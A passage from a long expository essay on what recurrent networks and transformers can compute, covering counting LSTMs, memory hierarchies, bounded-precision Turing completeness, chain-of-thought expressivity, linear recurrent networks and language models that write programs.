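| aⁿbⁿ: first failure | n = 257 | n = 39 |
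| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: first failure | Just above n = 100 | n = 9 |
| aⁿbⁿ: accuracy on 1,000 test strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: accuracy on 1,000 test strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Plots of the LSTM's memory showed counters like those Gers and Schmidhuber had described, one for aⁿbⁿ and two for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The GRU had no recognizable counters and failed even on string lengths within its training range, all of which a finite automaton could have handled.

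The LSTM's gates never quite reached 0 or 1, so it counted in slightly uneven steps and small errors built up. When it failed on aⁿbⁿ, it began to accept strings with one b too many. The theory correctly predicted which network would learn to count, but training found only an approximation of the counter in the proof.

Counting may also matter outside formal languages. Weiss and colleagues point out that earlier systems for processing sentences with bracketed grammar, which requires tracking nesting, used LSTMs rather than GRUs, and they suggest this may not be a coincidence.

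### Ranking architectures by memory

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, generalize this comparison into a classification. They first simplify each network by multiplying all its weights by a larger and larger number. A sigmoid unit with an input of 0.5 outputs 0.62, but with weights 20 times larger it outputs 0.99995. In the limit, every gate is fully open or fully closed. They call the result a saturated network and treat it as a model of what the original can do reliably. Saturating Siegelmann and Sontag's network would turn its units into threshold units and destroy the stacks, which depend on values between 0 and 1.

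They then count how many different states the network can reach on inputs of up to n symbols. If the number is 2^T(n), the network has T(n) bits of usable memory:

| Usable memory | Saturated networks | What they can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Simple recurrent network, GRU | One of a fixed number of states |
| Proportional to log n | LSTM, quasi-recurrent network | Counters |
| Proportional to n | Network with a stack | The whole input |

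For an input of 1,000 symbols, log₂ n is about 10, so the difference between the last two rows is large.

The quasi-recurrent network is a faster relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols. It can count, but the count can't affect how it updates its state. Merrill and colleagues describe this difference with a second property, "rational recurrence". A network is rationally recurrent if its state can be computed by weighted finite automata, which multiply the weights along each path and add up the results. The quasi-recurrent network has this property and the LSTM doesn't.

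One example is the set of strings that begin with aⁿbⁿ, with n at least 1, and continue in any way. An LSTM can recognize them by detecting when its counter returns to zero and storing that result. A single-layer quasi-recurrent network can't, however powerful the classifier that reads its final state. Merrill and colleagues prove this with two strings built from long blocks. The first is aʲbʲaʲbʲaʲbʲ. The second is the same except that one b is moved from the first block of b's to the second, so it doesn't begin with aⁿbⁿ. The same short windows of symbols appear equally often in both, so the counters receive the same updates in a different order and finish with the same values.

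To test the predictions on ordinary networks, they trained on strings of 64 symbols and tested on strings of up to 2,048. The LSTM and a two-layer quasi-recurrent network learned the language, and a single-layer quasi-recurrent network did worse, as predicted. An erratum corrects part of the experiments, which had used a weaker version of the quasi-recurrent network than the theory describes. On a second language, where the numbers of a's and b's must differ by less than five, the corrected single-layer network was perfect at 64 symbols, but its performance dropped sooner than the others' as the strings got longer.

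The score at 64 symbols is not very informative here, because a network that counts only up to a small limit would also do well. The difference between the two counts in a random string of that length is typically only about 8, compared with about 45 at 2,048 symbols. The results matched the hierarchy's predictions fairly well, although the theorems mostly cover saturated networks and their extension to trained ones is a hypothesis.

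### Universality with a memory that grows

Siegelmann herself returned to the problem of precision. Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, first reduced the original kind of network to 40 units. A machine with q states and m tape symbols needs

2m + ⌈log₂ q⌉ + qm + 5

units, and they used a universal machine with six states and four symbols. They then added 14 units and two "growing memory modules" to get a universal network of 54 units in which no number needs more than a fixed number of digits.

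Each module is a stack of numbers. Suppose a number can hold three tape symbols and eight symbols lie on one side of the head. The network keeps the nearest two, and the module stores the other six as two numbers. The network pushes a number onto the stack when its own part of the tape is full and pops one when that part is empty. Most of the tape therefore stays unchanged at any moment, and three updates of the network simulate one step of the machine regardless of the tape's length.

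This removes the least realistic assumption of 1991, but only by moving the unlimited memory somewhere else. According to Chung and Siegelmann, a universal network needs unlimited precision, an unlimited number of neurons, or a separate memory that can grow. A network with none of these can simulate only machines whose tape has a fixed length, and the number of neurons it needs is proportional to that length. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) notes that the Neural Turing Machine has the same limit, because its tape doesn't grow with the input.

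So in this result, a recurrent network of fixed size and precision is Turing complete only when combined with a growing stack. Chung and Siegelmann extend their proof to stack-augmented networks in general, so it gives stronger theoretical support to the designs of 1993 and 2015 than to plain recurrent networks. The proof only covers what these networks can compute. The growing modules are not differentiable, and Chung and Siegelmann leave how to train them to future work.

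Other researchers reduced the simulation time or extended the range of languages that a network can recognize. *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism* (Mali, Kifer and Ororbia, 2023) describes a 13-neuron network that simulates any Turing machine in real time. Its connections multiply several values together, much as Pollack's did. The nondeterministic stack network of 2022 tracks many possible stacks at once. Its designers prove that it can recognize every context-free language, the class that nondeterministic stack machines recognize.

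### 20,910 networks on fifteen tasks

These proofs suggest which networks should do well on which tasks if training succeeds. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on a large scale in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500.

They compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a simple network with Joulin and Mikolov's stack, one with a tape, and a transformer, which processes all the symbols in parallel. Each training run lasted a million steps with 128 new examples per step, so the networks didn't lack data. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best run. Delétang and colleagues counted 90% or more as success:

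| Level of the hierarchy | Tasks | Simple network | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (finite automaton) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Deterministic context-free (stack) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Context-sensitive (tape as long as the input) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Here are the scores on some of the tasks. Guessing would get about 50% on all of them except sorting, where it would get 20%:

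| Task | Simple network | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sort a string of five symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

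The simple network solved only the regular tasks. The LSTM also solved the sorting task, which needs only a counter for each of the five symbols. The stack and the tape each let the network solve tasks about one level higher in the hierarchy. The transformer's results did not fit the hierarchy, since it failed on some of the easiest tasks and succeeded on one of the harder ones. No network solved the multiplication task, which takes more steps than they had.

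Delétang and colleagues also examined how some of the successful networks worked. In the simple network that checked for an even number of 1s, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer so far and the last symbol. In arithmetic with brackets, the stack network pushed its current result onto the stack at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one, as a programmer would.

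The tape network could jump along the tape by exactly the length of the input, which helps with tasks such as writing a string twice, and it could get extra steps to work before it had to answer. Its 100% score on addition was measured on sampled sums, which would rarely contain the long carries on which the Neural GPU had failed.

The theory only partly explains the failures. A simple recurrent network with finite precision can't reverse strings of every length, but this one had 256 units, so even with one bit per unit it had room for a string of 200 symbols. It still did only slightly better than guessing on average. For strings between 41 symbols and the real limit of the network's memory, the failures come from the solution that training found.

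### Whether the training was at fault

Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that when an architecture failed, suitable weights might still exist, and that they "were simply unable to find such a configuration with our training protocol". A different protocol might therefore move an architecture up or down the hierarchy.

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues raised the related objection that the Chomsky hierarchy ranks machines that accept or reject strings, while the DeepMind networks turned one string into another. Delétang and colleagues had avoided accept-or-reject training because there is no general way to choose a sufficient set of invalid strings. Butoi and colleagues generated half of their invalid strings at random and made the other half by changing a few symbols in valid ones. For each of 18 languages, they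 trained five-layer networks with about 64,000 weights on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500 symbols.

They also separated two questions that the earlier study had combined. To see what a network tends to learn by itself, they used only strings of up to 40 symbols to decide when to stop training, and averaged ten runs. To see what it can learn with some guidance, they made that decision with strings of up to 80 symbols and took the best of 40 runs. These are the percentages of test strings classified correctly, where guessing gets about 50%:

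| Language | Simple network, average | Simple network, best | LSTM, average | LSTM, best | Transformer, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last symbols match | 60 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Odd number of 1s | 71 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 60 |
| More 1s than 0s | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| A string, a marker, its reverse | 70 | 95 | 74 | 95 | 87 |
| Correct binary addition | 74 | 92 | 74 | 92 | 88 |
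| Correct sorting | 84 | 96 | 69 | 83 | 88 |

The gap between the average and the best run supports the objection. On the first language, a typical simple network got barely more than half the strings right, although the best run was perfect. The longer strings may have helped, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because one column is an average and the other is a maximum. The ranking of the architectures also changed on several tasks. The simple network did better than in the DeepMind study, perhaps because it had more layers, a different activation function and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It beat the LSTM at checking sorted strings, where counters should have given the LSTM an advantage.

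But the main pattern held. No architecture was perfect on any language beyond the regular ones and "more 1s than 0s", which needs one counter. Making the networks larger mostly didn't help. The high scores on the harder languages are misleading. On binary addition, the recurrent networks that reached 92% misclassified only strings that had the right format but the wrong sum. They could evidently recognize the format but not reliably check the addition.

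Lan and colleagues go further and blame the error function for such failures, because their hand-built LSTM for aⁿbⁿ was not at an optimum of any of the usual error functions. They argue that the failures are not "training misfortunes" that more data, more steps or a better search over settings would fix. Abudy and colleagues later found that gradient descent drifts away from perfect weights, which supports this view because a network that starts with the right weights can't have failed through an unlucky start.

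I think this is right about standard training on short strings with ordinary error functions, but too strong as a claim about recurrent networks in general.

Gers and colleagues used a different training method, and their LSTM counted to 1,000. Papazov and colleagues' controllers, which learned from step-by-step records and had the growing memory that the theory requires, added 5,000-digit numbers.

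## 2019 to 2026: the same question asked of transformers and new recurrent networks

### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

While theorists were working out what recurrent networks can do with limited precision, most of the field stopped using them. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. It overtook recurrent networks first in translation and then in language modeling. Its main advantage was faster training. A transformer can process every position of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network has to compute each state from the one before.

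A transformer moves information between positions by attention, which resembles the content lookup of the Neural Turing Machine. Position i produces a query q(i), and every earlier position j offers a key k(j) and a value v(j). Position i then receives

Σⱼ α(i, j) v(j), where α(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₗ exp(q(i)·k(l)/√d)

and d is the length of the keys. Each layer does this once for every position and then applies a small feedforward network. The number of layers is fixed, so a model with 32 layers does 32 rounds of attention to choose the next word, whether the text so far has ten words or 10,000. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, name this as a weakness, because tracking something through a long series of changes takes sequential steps. The cost of attention also grows with the square of the text's length.

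Transformers don't fit neatly into the hierarchy of automata either. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that without information about word order, a transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols. Such a transformer must give the same output for "ab" and "aabb", so it can't distinguish an odd number of a's from an even number, although a two-state automaton can. But it can recognize strings with more a's than b's, which no finite automaton can do.

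### A tape made of past outputs

Real transformers receive a code for each position as well as each symbol. With these codes, Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019, transformers are Turing complete. Their network produces one output vector per step of the simulated machine and reads all its earlier outputs before producing the next. The latest output holds the machine's control state and the symbol under its head. From there, one step works like this:

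1. A feedforward network looks up the rule, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. Attention averages all the moves so far. The average and the number of steps together determine which cell the head is on now.
3. Attention finds the most recent step at which the head was on that cell, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Nothing ever erases a symbol. The network stores a history of writes and works out the contents of a cell when it needs them:

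| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Input | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 2 | Input | 0 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 1, from step 1 | 0 | Right |
| 4 | 2 | 0, from step 2 | 1 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 0, from step 3 | ... | ... |

The construction uses one layer to read the input and three to produce the outputs. Its vectors have 2s + 4m + 11 numbers for a machine with s states and m symbols, or 41 numbers for seven states and four symbols.

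The proof assumes numbers with unlimited digits and hard attention, which selects the best match instead of averaging over all positions. The network needs the unlimited digits to tell positions apart. With fixed precision there are only finitely many position codes, so adding them has the same effect as enlarging the alphabet. The result about proportions then applies again, so the transformer is no longer Turing complete.

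Pérez and colleagues proved the Neural GPU Turing complete by making its grid imitate a recurrent network. Each column in turn combines its input symbol with the state from the previous column, and the last column keeps updating the state for as long as necessary. The result then follows from Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, so it also requires numbers with unlimited digits. Working through the columns in turn is an odd use of a network built to update every cell in parallel, and the proof has little to do with how Neural GPUs learned to multiply.

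The proof depends on the grid having edges. If its two ends were joined in a ring, the network couldn't distinguish repeating inputs of different lengths and would no longer be Turing complete. Pérez and colleagues suggest that this may be related to the errors Neural GPUs make on very regular inputs, such as 11111111 × 11111111, but they leave the question open.

### Written reasoning as memory

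A language model outputs words, not exact vectors. In the early 2020s, researchers began having models write intermediate steps before an answer, a method called chain of thought. The model reads these steps as it continues, so they can serve as its history of writes.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results place transformers without written steps inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve these problems using threshold gates like McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. The class includes addition and parity, but most theorists believe it excludes tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles. Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they can write unlimited steps.

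William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published the best-known proof of this kind in 2024. Each written token records one machine step, as each output vector did in the 2019 proof, and the precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A computation of a million steps needs numbers of about 20 bits, up to a constant factor. Siegelmann and Sontag's network might need two million bits in a single number for the same computation, because it stores the tape in the number's digits.

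Writing out intermediate steps helps a recurrent network much less than it helps a transformer. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proves that a recurrent language model with constant precision is still equivalent to a finite automaton when it writes out its reasoning, although the automaton is a more general kind of probabilistic one. The network can't look back at what it wrote, so anything it needs later must fit in its state.

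Researchers later tried to remove the need for growing precision as well. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) treats the model's context window, the recent text it can read, as a queue. At each step the model reads the oldest token in the window and writes a new one at the end, so the simulated tape cycles through the window. The window must be as long as the tape, and simulating one machine step can take about as many tokens as the tape has cells.

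Li and Wang add that a fixed transformer of this kind could run Leonid Levin's universal search, which solves any search problem as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor. That constant is usually far too large for the method to be useful. Their remark gives no reason to expect training to produce such a transformer, but people made much the same inference in 2014 when they concluded that recurrent networks could learn programs because they were Turing complete.

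*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with finite precision is Turing complete, even if it writes out intermediate steps. For example, such a model must get some sums of the form 1 + 1 + ... + 1 wrong, because its position codes eventually repeat and its smallest attention weights round to zero. This does not contradict Li and Wang's result, because they adjust the position codes to the length of the window, while Qiao and colleagues keep everything fixed.

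Brösamle and Eckstein's *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) came closest to describing the models people actually use. Their transformers use ordinary soft attention and rounded numbers, but need more layers as a result. Almost every value inside the network is −1, 0 or 1, and extra units correct any value that has drifted from one of these by up to a quarter. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

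| Proof | Attention | What must grow with the computation | Outputs needed for T machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Hard | Digits, without limit | About T |
| 2024 | Hard | Digits, with log T | Proportional to T |
| 2025 | Hard | Context window, with the tape length S | Up to T · S |
| 2026 | Soft | Depth and width, with log T | Proportional to T |

The context grows in every row of the table, much as Chung and Siegelmann's recurrent network needed a growing stack. Qiao and colleagues restore universality in the same way, by giving a fixed model an external memory and a few simple tools.

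### What training finds

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson checked seven theories of what transformers can do against trained models that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. They trained a four-layer transformer on each of 19 tasks, with inputs of up to 256 symbols and up to 65,536 examples. A task counted as learned if at least one of five runs scored 90% or more at the large sizes.

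The TC⁰ limit allows 17 of the 19 tasks, but the transformer learned only eight of them. It failed on the other nine, including binary addition. It also failed, as predicted, on the two tasks that TC⁰ rules out under standard conjectures. Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. An "easy" prediction often comes from weights constructed by hand, or only means that nobody has ruled the task out.

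The transformers couldn't even fit their training data on parity, although suitable weights exist in theory. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed an explanation in 2024. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, and they proved that weights that compute such a function sit in a narrow dip of the error surface, where a small change to the weights stops them from working. Siegelmann and Sontag's stack weights are fragile in a similar way.

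The most accurate theory, C-RASP, was right about 16 of the 19 tasks. It describes a transformer as a program that can move information between positions only by counting, for example how many earlier symbols were 1s. When Altabaa and colleagues trained on up to 32 symbols and tested on up to 256, C-RASP also predicted length generalization best, with 13 of 16 correct.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) used the same theory in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* to study whether a model can learn written reasoning that still works on longer problems than those in its training data. They assume an ideal learner, which fits every example up to some length with the simplest transformer available. If the reasoning uses a fixed set of symbols, even this learner generalizes reliably to greater lengths only on problems in TC⁰, so requiring length generalization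 removes the additional power that written steps provide.

One obstacle is the third step of the 2019 proof, finding the most recent write to a cell. Kraus and colleagues avoid this step by having the model record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the record later contains 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. Two changes led to 1 and one led away from it, so the cell now holds 1. The model computes this by counting the changes, without finding the most recent one. They also give every cell its own name, called a "signpost", so a longer tape needs more names. With both techniques, the ideal learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length.

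They tested this by training small transformers in the ordinary way on problems of length up to 30, then testing them on lengths up to 60. On parity, transformers that recorded changes worked reliably at twice the training length, where those using the usual format failed. On shuffles of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes helped further. These figures come from the best three runs for each format, chosen partly for how well they did on longer problems. The gains are small compared with that of the 2002 LSTM, which counted to 1,000 after training up to 10.

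A 2025 paper, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proves a result about gradient descent for one such shuffling task. According to Kraus and colleagues, this result also requires a growing set of names, in this case for the reasoning steps.

Brösamle and Eckstein got much further with Sudoku. They trained transformers to imitate a standard search program, which tries a digit and goes back when it gets stuck. One version wrote a single long record of the search. Another paused after every 512 tokens, wrote a summary of the current position, and continued from the summary alone. With six layers, the single-record version failed on many puzzles that needed fewer tokens than its training limit of 16,384. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Proofs about what networks can represent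 rarely predict what will help training, but this result matched one in which depth grows instead of precision.

A larger model that used summaries was trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens to solve. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each take one to nine million tokens. If errors are independent, that is less than one fatal error in about twelve million tokens. But a Sudoku search needs the same amount of memory however long it runs, so no summary in the test was much larger than those in training. The model also learned from a complete record of the search, as Reed and de Freitas's network did for sorting, so it didn't have to discover the method.

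### The return of recurrence

Recurrent networks came back in a form that avoids their main disadvantage in training. A linear recurrent network updates its state without a function like tanh:

H(t) = A(t) H(t−1) + B(t)

A(t) and B(t) are matrices that depend on the current input. Two steps together give

H(2) = A(2)A(1) H(0) + A(2)B(1) + B(2)

which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore combine neighboring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and get through 1,024 steps in ten rounds.

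Early versions of these networks couldn't track parity. The natural method is to multiply the state by −1 for every 1 in the input and leave it alone for every 0. But these networks allowed only multipliers (strictly, eigenvalues of A) between 0 and 1, which never change a sign. Riccardo Grazzi and others proved that such a network can't solve parity with finite precision, as *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarizes. The multiplier also has to depend on the input, according to *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025). A constant −1 would flip the state's sign at every symbol and track only the length of the string.

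A network called DeltaNet shows how small the repair is. It uses

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1, and β originally lay between 0 and 1. Letting β go up to 2 allows a multiplier of −1. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, then A swaps the two entries of the state, which is what a program does when it exchanges two variables.

Such a network can represent exact state tracking, but training doesn't always preserve it. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) describes networks that started from exact weights, with the added term B switched off. Training turned the term on and destroyed length generalization, much as it had moved Abudy and colleagues' networks away from perfect weights. In other runs, the network learned the exact automaton, but the added term hid it. Removing that term after training, without retraining, restored exact generalization in 18 of 20 runs.

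Linear updates also have trouble removing errors. A swap moves an error from one entry to another without shrinking it, so errors accumulate. In one experiment in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), an error injected into the state never went away, and the network failed the tests beyond length 400. The saturating units of older recurrent networks correct such errors, but they prevent this kind of parallel training.

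Many recent language models combine recurrence with attention. In Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, three of every four layers use a version of DeltaNet. Merrill and colleagues compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of long documents with 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer scored 70.9 when both used the same method of extending the context. The hybrid scored 85.0 with a different method.

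The two kinds of layer compensate for each other's weaknesses. A recurrent layer stores about one megabyte however long the text is, so it loses details. A full attention layer can store 512 megabytes after 32,000 tokens and can look up any earlier token, but it is poor at tracking changes. Merrill and colleagues prove that some problems related to running code need both. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious why this should improve scores on a test like MMLU, and offer a separate theory for that.

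Another way to bring recurrence back is to run the same transformer layers repeatedly before producing a word. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a way to get around the fixed number of layers while keeping the intermediate steps inside the network. The method resembles the repeated updates of the Neural GPU, and its results are similar. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that looped transformers can work on problems longer than those in training, but that at extreme lengths small errors accumulate because the network does little to correct them. A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the network went through the intended steps, because some tasks allow shortcuts. *PAR* (2026), a paper on state tracking with this kind of recurrence, also notes that hidden steps make the reasoning less transparent than written ones.

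### Predicting what a program does

The closest successor to *Learning to Execute*, which trained an LSTM to predict the output of short Python programs, is Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. Their programs shuffle five variables and sometimes print one of them, for example:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b, c, d, e = c, a, b, e, d
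print(b)
```

The output is 1. The network learns to predict the next token, so it gets direct information about the variables only where the program prints something. Siems and colleagues trained networks with 280 million weights on programs of 8 to 64 commands, with a print at least every eight commands. They started with easier programs, as Zaremba and Sutskever had. DeltaNet with β up to 2 also handled programs of 128 commands that printed only every 16 commands. The transformer and the original DeltaNet did not learn to track the variables.

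The successful network learned the mechanism that the theory requires. A single component in layer 12 set β to almost exactly 2 for most commands. Limiting that component to β = 1 badly reduced the network's accuracy, while limiting any other component in the layer made no difference.

These programs are easier than most real code because every change appears in the network's input. Suppose a program instead swaps two variables only if a random number is below one half. The network has to keep a probability for each possible order. When the program prints a variable, the output rules out one order, so the network should set that order's probability to zero and scale the other up to 1. A linear update can't do that scaling, so with repeated swaps and prints the stored probability goes from 1 to ½, then ¼, and eventually becomes too small to represent. Siems and colleagues conclude that nonlinear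 recurrent networks, the older kind, can be better at this.

Pretrained language models also benefit when the text shows how variables' values change. Kraus and colleagues gave three open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, a list of assignments and asked for the final values without intermediate reasoning. The models did much better when each line had a comment such as "node_b: 1 -> 0".

Moving the intermediate results outside the model also helps. Qiao and colleagues tested three open models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. The models either worked out the answer in a single response or chose and calculated one operation at a time, with a simple tool writing each result back into the expression. The tool did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on whether the model was right. At 30 operators, the models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate with the tool.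 On short expressions they were sometimes no better or slightly worse with it, because each additional call to the model was another chance to make a mistake.

### Programs that language models write

By late 2026 the most common way for a neural network to produce a program is to write it as text and have an ordinary computer run it. To add two 2,000-bit numbers, a language model only has to write "print(a + b)", and the Python interpreter handles the carries, however long they are. When Altabaa and colleagues tested five language models on binary addition without running code or writing out their reasoning, none reached 90% accuracy at the largest size.

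Language models have also found algorithms that nobody knew. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, is satisfied. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. This contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that no such algorithm exists. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI separately refuted the hypothesis in the same month, with a machine-checked proof.

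On one reading, this fulfils the hope of 2014 and goes well beyond it. Researchers wanted gradient descent to produce a system that could come up with algorithms, and it has. The 2015 networks that learned from execution traces could only imitate a procedure someone already had, whereas no one had a 2^o(n) algorithm for 3-SAT to imitate. On this view, it hardly matters that the program is in the model's output rather than its weights, since a universal Turing machine doesn't keep its programs in its fixed rules either. Schmidhuber had long hoped that a network's weights might hold a method for producing learning algorithms, and a model that writes new algorithms on request is at least close to that.

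The other reading is that this is a different achievement from the original plan, in which training on inputs and outputs would find weights that were themselves the program. A language model instead learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including many programs and explanations of how they work. The ordinary computer that runs its code can then repeat an exact operation any number of times without drifting, which the trained networks kept failing to learn. This approach has more in common with DeepCoder, where a network guided a search for source code, than with the Neural Turing Machine. The network also doesn't need to be Turing complete, because writing a ten-line program takes only one step per token, plus any reasoning that comes first.

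The first reading is right about the goal, and the second is right about the method. The argument from Turing completeness was about the method, since it inferred what training would put into the weights from what the weights could represent. A model that writes correct code is therefore not much evidence for that argument.

Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku solver is a better test of the original idea. Its search procedure is in the weights, its written record serves as the tape, and it stays accurate for millions of steps, although Brösamle and Eckstein had to write the search program first.
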